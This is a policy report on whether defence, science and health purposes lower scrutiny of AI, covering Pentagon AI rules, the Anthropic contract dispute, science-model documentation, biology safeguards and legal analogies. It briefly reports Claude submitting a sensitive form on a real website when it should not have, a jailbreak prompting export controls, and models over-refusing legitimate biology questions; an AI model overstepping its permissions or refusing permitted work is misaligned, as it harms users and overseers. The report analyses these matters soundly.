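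The board is also not very independent. The under secretary who runs it receives monthly progress reports on the strategy's seven lead projects, so one official is responsible for both the projects' speed and the rules that might slow them.

Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline is the same regardless of the hazard. One lead project gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff, while another develops AI agents for battle management, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Thirty days may be enough to check a program that drafts emails, but it is very little time to check one that helps plan attacks.

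Speed can also improve safety. A new model is often more accurate than the one it replaces, so a slow review could leave soldiers with the less reliable version. Field trials can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, provided someone looks for them, and Hegseth asked for feedback from operators within days. But he ordered staff to measure deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, none of which directly measures errors or injuries. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and effect on the mission. He also ordered a new benchmark for "model objectivity", but it is meant to detect ideological bias.

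The strategy also makes it harder to refuse access to data. Anyone in the department who denies a data request from its AI office must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. The office can direct the release of any data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines.

### Staff cuts at the weapons-testing office

The Pentagon reduced its capacity for testing before Hegseth announced the AI strategy. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee how the armed forces test new weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its workforce. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth expected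 the changes to save $300 million a year and get weapons deployed faster.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They thought this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because work stopped on a support contract.

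After the order, the office removed 90 programmes from its list. Some had ended or been merged, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. If no new programmes were added, 83 remained, and the office would have gone from about 0.6 civilian employees per programme to less than 0.4. Each remaining employee would then have had more programmes to oversee, even though the list was shorter.

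These cuts are weak evidence that a defence purpose reduces scrutiny of AI, because they affected all kinds of weapons. Some former officials doubted that the cuts would affect safety. The staff who warned of more risk were describing their own workload, and more risk does not necessarily mean faulty weapons. But the cuts leave a smaller office to oversee testing just as Hegseth wants to field AI faster. Staff also told GAO that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee programmes on that route.

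### The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits

Hegseth's memorandum also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. The department had been demanding similar terms from Anthropic since autumn 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024.

Anthropic sells separate versions of Claude to commercial and national security users, which allows an unusually direct comparison. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the national security version, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also less restrictive than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations.

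A national security purpose therefore brought lighter controls on use but more security vetting. Officials spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance, and they approved Claude for sensitive government data. This kind of vetting mainly protects secrets and would not show how often Claude mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

Anthropic kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans in its terms for the Pentagon. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

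Hegseth had a fair point that the government should decide how the military uses AI, since voters can remove a government but not a technology company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department makes military decisions. Anthropic's limits were also a weak safeguard, because the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. But requiring only that uses be lawful is a weak limit too, because many of the rules on military AI are policies that the department writes itself and that its new board may be able to waive. Removing a supplier's conditions would matter less if Congress had set its own.

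After the refusal, Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a company as a possible source of spying or sabotage. He relied on two statutes, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic under one statute, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and officials were still discussing the use of Mythos, a model Anthropic had at first released only to selected organisations.

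On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

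The Pentagon is replacing Claude. MeriTalk reports that it had completed about two-thirds of the switch by June. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to keep using Anthropic's technology.

Government lawyers also argued in the case that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If that is true of Claude, it is also true of the models that will replace it. That argument is hard to reconcile with a plan to deploy each new model within 30 days.

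### Remaining checks on military AI

A US military AI system can still face several kinds of review. The Barrier Removal Board cannot remove reviews required by statute, but it may be able to remove those required only by department policy.

| Check | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing and approval of autonomous weapons | Department policy |
| Legal review | Whether a new weapon is lawful under the law of war | Department policy |
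| Operational testing | Whether a major weapon works in realistic conditions | Statute |
| Inspector general | Audits and investigations, often after the event | Statute |
| Congress | Budgets, hearings and required reports | Constitution and statute |

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, is the most relevant to AI. It requires weapons to be tested realistically and designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must normally approve a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input, both before development and before the armed forces use it. This approval process is more demanding than the one M-25-21 requires for a civilian agency's high-impact AI. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military needs, but not the legal review. Congress has required the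 department to report changes to the directive, so lawmakers should at least learn if the department permanently weakens it.

EU countries must also check whether new weapons are lawful, because they are all parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own policy. Lawyers can find a weapon lawful in principle without measuring how often its software makes mistakes, so a legal review cannot replace testing.

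The inspector general can investigate such mistakes, but the secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security. President Trump also dismissed the department's inspector general in January 2025. Congress is more independent and can examine classified programmes. GAO's audit of the weapons-testing office, for example, followed a request in a Senate report.

These checks work best for weapons. A program that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to an officer is arguably not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 may not cover it. Palantir's Maven system does this kind of work, and it reportedly helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

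Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses its models.

Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether better testing would have saved the children. No software test could have updated the intelligence about that school, but a test using outdated intelligence might have shown whether Maven would flag it and whether the officers who used Maven would notice it.

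## AI companies' science, health and security announcements

AI companies, like the Pentagon, mostly decide for themselves what to tell outsiders about the safety of their systems. When a company releases a major general-purpose model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes how the company tested the model and what risks it found. If a beneficial purpose lowers scrutiny, we would expect companies to publish less of this information about systems they present as serving science, health or security.

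According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card with each release of its general models and a risk report every three to six months. It also reports some misbehaviour separately, such as a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic writes these documents itself, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test, but they give outsiders specific claims to question.

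### Five announcements compared

The table compares each of five announcements with a general model from the same company and roughly the same period.

| Announcement | Safety information | Who had access | General model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, May 2024) | Summary of consultations with more than 50 experts | Anyone, through a website for noncommercial use; academics could request the weights from November 2024 | Gemini 1.5: technical report with safety tests |
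| AI co-scientist (Google, February 2025) | Results from 1,200 harmful test requests | Selected testers | Gemini 2.5 Pro: model card about three weeks after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | System card, plus a test by the UK AI Security Institute | Selected organisations | Claude Fable 5: system card |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI, April 2026) | Performance results; no system card or misuse test mentioned in the announcement | Approved organisations | GPT-5.5: outside biology tests before release |
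| Enzyme discovery (Anthropic, September 2026) | Short statement on laboratory safety | Anthropic's own scientists | Claude Mythos 5: system card |

A beneficial purpose does not always mean less documentation. Google published safety results for its AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, when it announced the system. A month later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and it published the model card (a shorter version of a system card) about three weeks after that. The five announcements compared here were hand-picked from three companies, so they cannot show how common a practice is, and replacing even one could change the overall pattern.

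Google's researchers gave the AI co-scientist 1,200 harmful research goals on 40 topics, and it rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the system refuses openly harmful requests, but the test didn't cover what it might reveal while working on an ordinary request.

For AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind described whom it had consulted and how it thought about biosecurity, but reported no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Many chatbot tests would not apply, because AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of molecules rather than answering questions. A fair comparison with Gemini would need a hazard test built for structure prediction, and in 2024 developers had no widely used test like that.

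### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is the best example of a science model with less safety documentation than a general one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents it as a model for biology and drug discovery that could help bring new treatments to patients sooner. OpenAI reports many test results, all of which measure how useful the model is. It beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research skills, and improved most at designing the DNA and enzymes needed to clone genes. Dyno Therapeutics, an outside company, helped test it on unpublished RNA sequences. The model's best of ten attempts at predicting what a sequence does ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

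In that announcement and a later one, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, OpenAI mentions neither a system card nor any test of whether the model could help someone cause harm. It may have run such tests without describing them there. By contrast, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology before release.

The updated GPT-Rosalind includes GPT-5.5's coding and tool-use abilities, so tests of GPT-5.5 partly apply to it. The two models score similarly on some of OpenAI's benchmarks, such as long genomics problems, where GPT-Rosalind scored 21.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 20.4%. GPT-Rosalind had a clearer lead, 63.2% to 55.8%, on questions about real laboratory protocols, including troubleshooting. Chan and colleagues consider laboratory skill a substantial barrier to biological misuse, so a safety test of GPT-5.5 could miss the improvement most relevant to that risk.

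OpenAI describes how it screens the organisations that use GPT-Rosalind. This is real scrutiny, but of the users rather than the model. Neither announcement covers how much harm a dishonest employee of an approved company could do with GPT-Rosalind.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Techdirt suggested in June that the restriction was somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), gives some support to both views. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in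 finding flaws was unclear.

Mythos Preview's defensive purpose did not reduce its safety documentation. Anthropic published a system card for the model even though most people could not use it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

The purpose did affect who could use the model. Anthropic gave defenders a capability that it withheld from everyone else, although finding and fixing a flaw takes much the same skill as finding and exploiting one. This was reasonable if the selected organisations were trustworthy and kept their access secure, since they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic chose the organisations itself, so the public had to trust its judgement.

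In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and passes some requests to a weaker model when they look like misuse. Mythos 5, a newer version of the restricted model, remained available only to vetted companies.

On 12 June, according to Techdirt, Anthropic shut down access to both models after the Trump administration imposed export controls. The trigger was a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, which Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported to the government. The government restricted Mythos 5, the model for vetted companies, as well as the one for the general public, so Mythos 5's defensive purpose did not protect it from intervention.

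### Press coverage of the enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's biology laboratory and its first result. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The new system has a similar layout, with an enzyme gene next to a long series of DNA repeats. Anthropic does not know what the system does.

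*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic told agents running Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. The agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, then filed 19 reports for people to read. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that Claude recognised the unusual repeats by reading the DNA directly.

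Much of the press coverage was about who deserved the credit. Martínez Ron (2026) reported in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared his data with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. The dispute was still in the news in October, when Hunt (2026) covered it in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

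The other main question was how independently the AI had worked. The Irish Times raised it in the headline *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) called the work a major advance because the AI had acted mostly on its own. Anthropic's documents suggest that the AI was partly independent. The agents searched alone, but the company's scientists then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

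Autonomy matters for safety, though journalists treated it mainly as a question of credit. The more steps an agent completes before a person looks at the results, the fewer chances anyone has to stop it. A delay of 21.5 hours is probably harmless in a search of public data on viruses that infect bacteria, but it would be more worrying if agents were looking for ways to change a human virus.

None of these five articles mentions biosafety in its headline or summary. This is weak evidence of neglect, because editors choose headlines for newsworthiness and the articles may cover much more. Some writers did raise the subject, including Eastman (2026), whose *Anthropic’s Wet Lab Raises Questions as AI Safety Warnings Mount* connected the laboratory with safety concerns three days before the announcement.

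*Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), published on the website Bot Mutiny, reports that Anthropic says it works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the lowest two of four, and does not handle pathogens that can infect humans. Human scientists do all the laboratory work. Anthropic's announcement describes no outside oversight, such as an external audit or a biosafety committee. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that the laboratory had caused harm or broken a rule.

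The light oversight probably stems from how the work was funded, not from its scientific purpose. A university with NIH funding would need a biosafety committee, but a private company without such funding generally has no equivalent federal duty, whether it is looking for gene-editing tools or better detergents. Reporters also had less reason to ask about biosafety because the hazard was low, and a dispute over stolen ideas was more newsworthy.

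Announcing a discovery, unlike releasing a model, gives nobody outside the company a new tool, but it can reveal abilities that the company did not measure when it wrote the system card. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and another model designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of their designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% typically in the field. Binding proteins are useful for making drugs, but results like these are also a reason to check whether an earlier risk assessment is out of date, which Anthropic can do in its regular risk reports.

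### Stricter rules for biology in general models

Users of general models often face more restrictions on biology than on other subjects, even when they are scientists with good reasons to ask. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before it had established that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology when it launched ChatGPT agent that July.

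Some biologists, including some interviewed by NTI, complain that these filters interfere with their work. A model like Fable 5 can reduce the problem by passing a suspicious request to a weaker model, which may still give the scientist an answer, though probably a worse one.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* measures two kinds of mistake by AI models: answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones. BioTIER is a benchmark of 542 prompts in three sets. Fifteen experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote the prompts by hand, and the team checked them in three rounds.

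| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Refuse the public but answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including topics close to the boundary | 144 | Answer everyone |

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. On the 398 prompts in the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. A few highly capable closed models were the most cautious. Every model with downloadable weights refused fewer than half of these prompts.

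Almost every model answered nearly all of the 144 harmless prompts. The lowest rate was 75%, from a model that refused about 36. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were usually close to a dangerous topic. SecureBio concludes that models can become safer without refusing much more legitimate science, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is an example. After Google changed its safeguards, the model's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, with no effect on its answers to harmless ones.

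The benchmark and the biologists' complaints may concern different questions, which would explain why these results seem to conflict with the complaints. A virologist's daily work can involve the dual-use topics in BioTIER's second set. If a chatbot refuses to discuss one of them with her, BioTIER counts the refusal as correct because the model has no proof of who she is, even though the refusal delays her work. Chatbots can therefore rarely refuse harmless biology questions and still often refuse people who study dangerous pathogens.

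BioTIER also does not yet test how well safeguards resist jailbreaks, cover other languages or grade the quality of answers, so a vague reply may count the same as detailed instructions. It covers only biology, so it cannot show how much stricter models are on biology than on chemistry. Its results can change quickly. Over three months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 came to refuse fewer dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed, so the safety documents a company publishes with a model may not describe its safeguards a few months later.

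Strict filters on closed models also protect less if someone can download a capable model that refuses very little. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, and says that even the best safeguards therefore offer "little practical security". That may be too pessimistic, since four months can be enough to prepare defences, and running a large open model takes money and skill. But a legitimate scientist may face the strictest controls while someone with worse intentions uses a less restricted model.

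### How companies check a user's purpose

Managed access is meant to help people like the virologist. A company checks who users are and why they need a capability, then gives approved users fewer restrictions. A beneficial purpose still counts in the user's favour, but only after the company has examined it. A purpose that a user only states in a conversation is much weaker evidence, because the company usually cannot verify it.

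OpenAI checks organisations, not individual scientists, before giving them GPT-Rosalind. An organisation must apply and pass what the company calls a "qualification and safety review process". It must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved people in a secure environment. At first only business customers in the United States could apply. OpenAI later opened the programme to organisations worldwide, and added a workspace for those without a business account.

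This division of labour is practical, because a drug company knows its employees better than OpenAI does. It also makes much of the protection depend on the customer. OpenAI does not say in the announcements how it verifies an applicant's controls, how often it rechecks them, or how many applicants it has rejected. NTI's proposed framework is stricter at its highest level, where users would have to document a specific project that needs the model.

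"Clear public benefit" is also a hard condition to apply. A large drug company or almost any medical laboratory can easily describe its work that way. The condition may exclude a few applicants with strange or trivial projects, but it is a weak guide to how dangerous the work is. The checks on security and staff access are more useful because they address how misuse could happen.

This is still a lot of scrutiny compared with most of the specialised biological models in Epoch AI's survey, which had no documented safeguards. GPT-Rosalind may have less published safety testing than GPT-5.5, but the public can't use it. Whether restricted access makes up for less published testing depends on how reliably applicants are vetted. Companies could make this easier to judge, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how many applications they receive, how many they refuse and how often they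 withdraw access.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government plans to combine the companies' models with its own scientific data and laboratories. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and advanced manufacturing. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, leads the programme and in December 2025 announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

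The order requires the department to build a platform that combines supercomputers, datasets, AI agents and specialised scientific models. The department must also review which of its robotic laboratories could run AI-directed experiments. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that Claude might one day run laboratory equipment but that the company is not doing this yet. The government programme could therefore give AI more control over physical experiments than Anthropic's own laboratory does.

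The order sets substantial security requirements. The platform must comply with rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains. The department must vet outside users and collaborators and set strict standards for their access to data and models. Partners must also follow privacy and export-control rules.

These requirements mainly protect the platform from spies and thieves. As with the Pentagon's vetting of Anthropic, a system can meet every security rule and still give dangerous advice to an authorised user. The order does not require anyone to test whether a model could help design a pathogen, or to assess an AI agent's reliability before it directs an experiment. The department must report every year on topics such as research progress and partnerships, but the order does not list accidents or misuse among them.

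Other rules fill part of the gap. The national laboratories have their own safety procedures for physical work, and the July 2026 policy on dangerous biology research applies to government-funded experiments. However, that policy normally excludes projects done only on a computer, and an AI programme does much of its biology that way. The companies' own tests cover their general models, but not necessarily the specialised models that government scientists train on data no company has seen.

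The Department of Energy could add safety reviews without a new order, since it decides how to run the platform. It employs experts on nuclear and biological threats who could test a model using classified information that companies cannot use. If the department required such testing, a model used for science could get better testing than a commercial release does.

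## How other fields limit exemptions by purpose

Other fields have used purpose-based exemptions for decades, long enough to show how people stretch them. International whaling law, EU chemicals law and the treaty against biological weapons all allow scientific or peaceful work, but each limits it differently.

### A court can test the claim: Japan's research whaling

The international whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the convention's other rules, and the permit holder can sell the meat. A ban on commercial whaling took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced it with a larger programme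 called JARPA II.

Under the convention, an outside committee of scientists commented on each research plan before a government issued permits, but the government did not have to follow its advice. In 2005, 63 participants declined to review the plan for JARPA II because the committee had not yet assessed the results of the first programme. Japan went ahead with the plan, and Australia sued in 2010, which led to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

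Japan at first argued that the court could overrule a permit only if the government's decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Few governments would lose under that standard. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable. The court then asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated scientific aims.

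On the first question, the judges declined to define scientific research, rejected Australia's proposed four-part definition, and accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific. They considered officials' private motives irrelevant, since governments often have several goals at once. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. For example, if a study needs 100 whales, a government can't permit 500 so that the extra meat will pay for the ship.

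Japan lost on the second question, mostly because of how many whales it planned to kill. JARPA II aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice as many as the previous programme, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan said it needed more whales because it now wanted to study how the species competed for food. But the court found that the two programmes had much the same aims and methods.

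The plan also did not explain most of the choices behind the figure of 850. One aim was to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. Japan calculated that if this share started at 90% and fell by 1.5% a year, researchers would need 663 whales a year to detect the decline within six years, but only 87 a year to detect it within twelve. The longer study would have killed 1,044 whales in total instead of 3,978. The court objected that the plan did not explain the choice of six years for minke whales, though it did not say that six years was wrong. Japan also never explained how that period fitted with the twelve years it had chosen for fin and humpback whales, when the programme was supposed to study all three species together. For fin and humpback whales, the target of 50 was too low, since according to the plan, measuring one important trend would take at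 least 131 of each species a year.

What the whalers actually caught made the plan look worse.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | About 850 | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after a two-year trial | None |

Japan blamed a ship fire and sabotage by anti-whaling activists for the low minke catches. The court thought sabotage might explain some of the shortfall, but catches had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan also said that smaller catches could still produce useful results, which raised the question of why it had needed a target of 850. It never revised its aims or targets to match its actual catches.

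By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims. The court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on methods such as skin samples and satellite tags. By twelve votes to four, the judges ruled that the programme was not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke its permits.

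Japan obeyed the order and cancelled its 2014–15 Antarctic hunt, but announced a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, according to the Taipei Times (2014). In the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice*, officials answered the court's criticisms one by one. The new programme would last 12 years, with a review after six, and would have a clearer basis for its sample size and a backup plan for low catches.

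Japan proposed killing whales for research, but a panel of outside experts found that "the current proposal does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", as quoted in the Government of Japan's *Proponents’ preliminary response to the Report of the Expert Panel*. The panel accepted that the usual way of finding a whale's age, from its earplugs, requires a dead whale. It still recommended more work before a final decision. It thought a gap of two or three years would do little harm to the research, but Japan considered it unnecessary to wait.

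The fleet killed 333 minke whales in the first season. The court had banned permits under JARPA II but not all future research whaling, so it is doubtful that the hunt violated the judgment, though WVTF's *Japanese Fleet Kills 333 Whales In The Antarctic* (2016) called it an "apparent violation". No court ever reviewed the new programme. Australia could no longer easily ask for a review, because in October 2015 Japan had excluded disputes about marine living resources from its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. *ICJ and Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains that the UN law of the sea treaty has its own procedures for such disputes, which can involve scientific experts.

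Japan left the whaling convention in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next month. *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*, by the Fisheries Agency of Japan, describes the country's current Antarctic research, which uses sightings, skin samples and satellite tags and kills no whales. This research counts whales and tracks their movements but doesn't measure their ages, so it doesn't prove that the earlier killing was unnecessary.

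The court's test could work for AI. If a company claimed that a model it uses internally was exempt from the EU's AI Act as scientific research, a judge could ask why a study of the model's reasoning requires 5,000 employees to use it for their daily work. The judge would not have to define science or guess at motives. This would be more flexible than the Act's "sole purpose" test, since a project with mixed motives could pass if the research alone justified its scale. But the whaling convention required Japan to submit a detailed plan, which the judges could compare with its catches, while a developer that relies on the AI Act's research exemption normally submits nothing.

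Courts are also slow. The judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began, and no order could undo the killing of whales during that time. An AI developer could release a model's weights in an afternoon, and the release would be just as hard to reverse.

### A quantity can cap the exemption: one tonne of a chemical

REACH, the chemicals law that Pistillo used as an analogy for the AI Act, relies less on judging why someone is using a chemical. Its research exemption has a one-tonne limit and requires controlled conditions, and Pistillo borrowed both. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017) interprets research broadly enough to include routine quality control in a laboratory.

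The exemption lets laboratories study some substances that factories can't use. Companies don't have to register any substance they make or import in quantities below one tonne, whatever its purpose. Research below that limit is also exempt from two stricter sets of rules, one that requires permission to use certain very hazardous substances and one that restricts or bans others.

The cap works mainly because an inspector can check it from purchase and production records, without deciding whether the work is really science. A company also knows in advance whether it qualifies. The limit applies to the whole company, so a firm with ten laboratories that each use 200 kilograms a year uses two tonnes and exceeds it. A firm therefore can't avoid the cap by dividing work among its laboratories, though a corporate group might still divide it among separate legal entities.

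Quantity is only a rough measure of danger, since a few grams of one substance can do more harm than a tonne of another. The requirement for controlled conditions helps make up for this. Laboratories must limit people's exposure and releases into the environment, for example by allowing only qualified staff to handle the substance and by collecting the waste. A university that sends a hazardous sample to another institute must also classify and label it, however small it is.

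A company that needs more than a tonne of a substance to develop a product can get a more limited exemption, from registration only. According to the European Chemicals Agency's *Scientific Research and Development (SR&D), Product and Process Orientated Research and Development* (2017), the company must notify the agency and list any participating customers. The agency can require that only those customers' staff handle the substance, that the public cannot get it, and that the company collects any leftovers for disposal. The exemption ends after five years unless the company justifies an extension.

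A similar cap for AI would need something to count, and each of the obvious candidates has a weakness.

| What to cap | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A company can count them if it runs the model on its own servers | Nobody can count the users of a downloaded model, and a single user could do serious harm |
| Computing power | Developers can estimate it before training begins | Some hazardous biological models are small, and retraining an existing model can take little computing power |
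| Capability | It is closest to the actual hazard | Somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether it is exempt, and later training can add abilities |

A cap on users would also miss people affected by a system they never use. When a hospital silently tests a cancer detector, six researchers may be the only users, but the system processes the scans of thousands of patients. Counting everyone whose data or treatment is involved would be more accurate, though harder.

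Lawmakers would have to lower a computing cap regularly to keep the same level of protection, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power. A tonne of benzene, by contrast, is as toxic now as when REACH took effect in 2007.

The nearest AI equivalent to the REACH exemption would probably combine a limit on the number of people affected with controlled conditions, such as keeping the model's weights on secure computers and checking who uses them, as companies do under managed access. A small research group could meet those conditions without a long assessment. Models that might help someone make a biological weapon would still need a capability test, because having few users does little to limit the damage one of them could do.

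### A treaty can ban by purpose: biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, uses purpose to define what it forbids. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty now has 189 member states.

The first article of the Biological Weapons Convention, reprinted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. A state has to be able to justify both what it holds and how much. A laboratory that tests vaccines could justify a few vials of anthrax bacteria but not several tonnes of dried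 spores.

The drafters could have listed banned agents instead. A list is easier to apply, but scientists could get around it by modifying a listed virus or inventing a new toxin. The general purpose criterion covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a toxin designed with AI in 2026, half a century after the treaty took effect.

The criterion applies less clearly to AI models, because model weights are not a biological agent or toxin. A government that used a model to develop a biological weapon would break the treaty, but a company that published the same model for medical research probably would not. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, includes AI-enabled risks among the threats that new measures under the treaty should cover.

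The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme. This was the treaty's greatest failure, and it had nothing to do with new technology. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medicines. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992.

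Soviet stocks of anthrax clearly broke the general purpose criterion, so a better definition would not have helped. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and did not require states to declare their laboratories. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there. Biopreparat's stated medical purpose was a good cover because no outsider had a right to check what was in its tanks.

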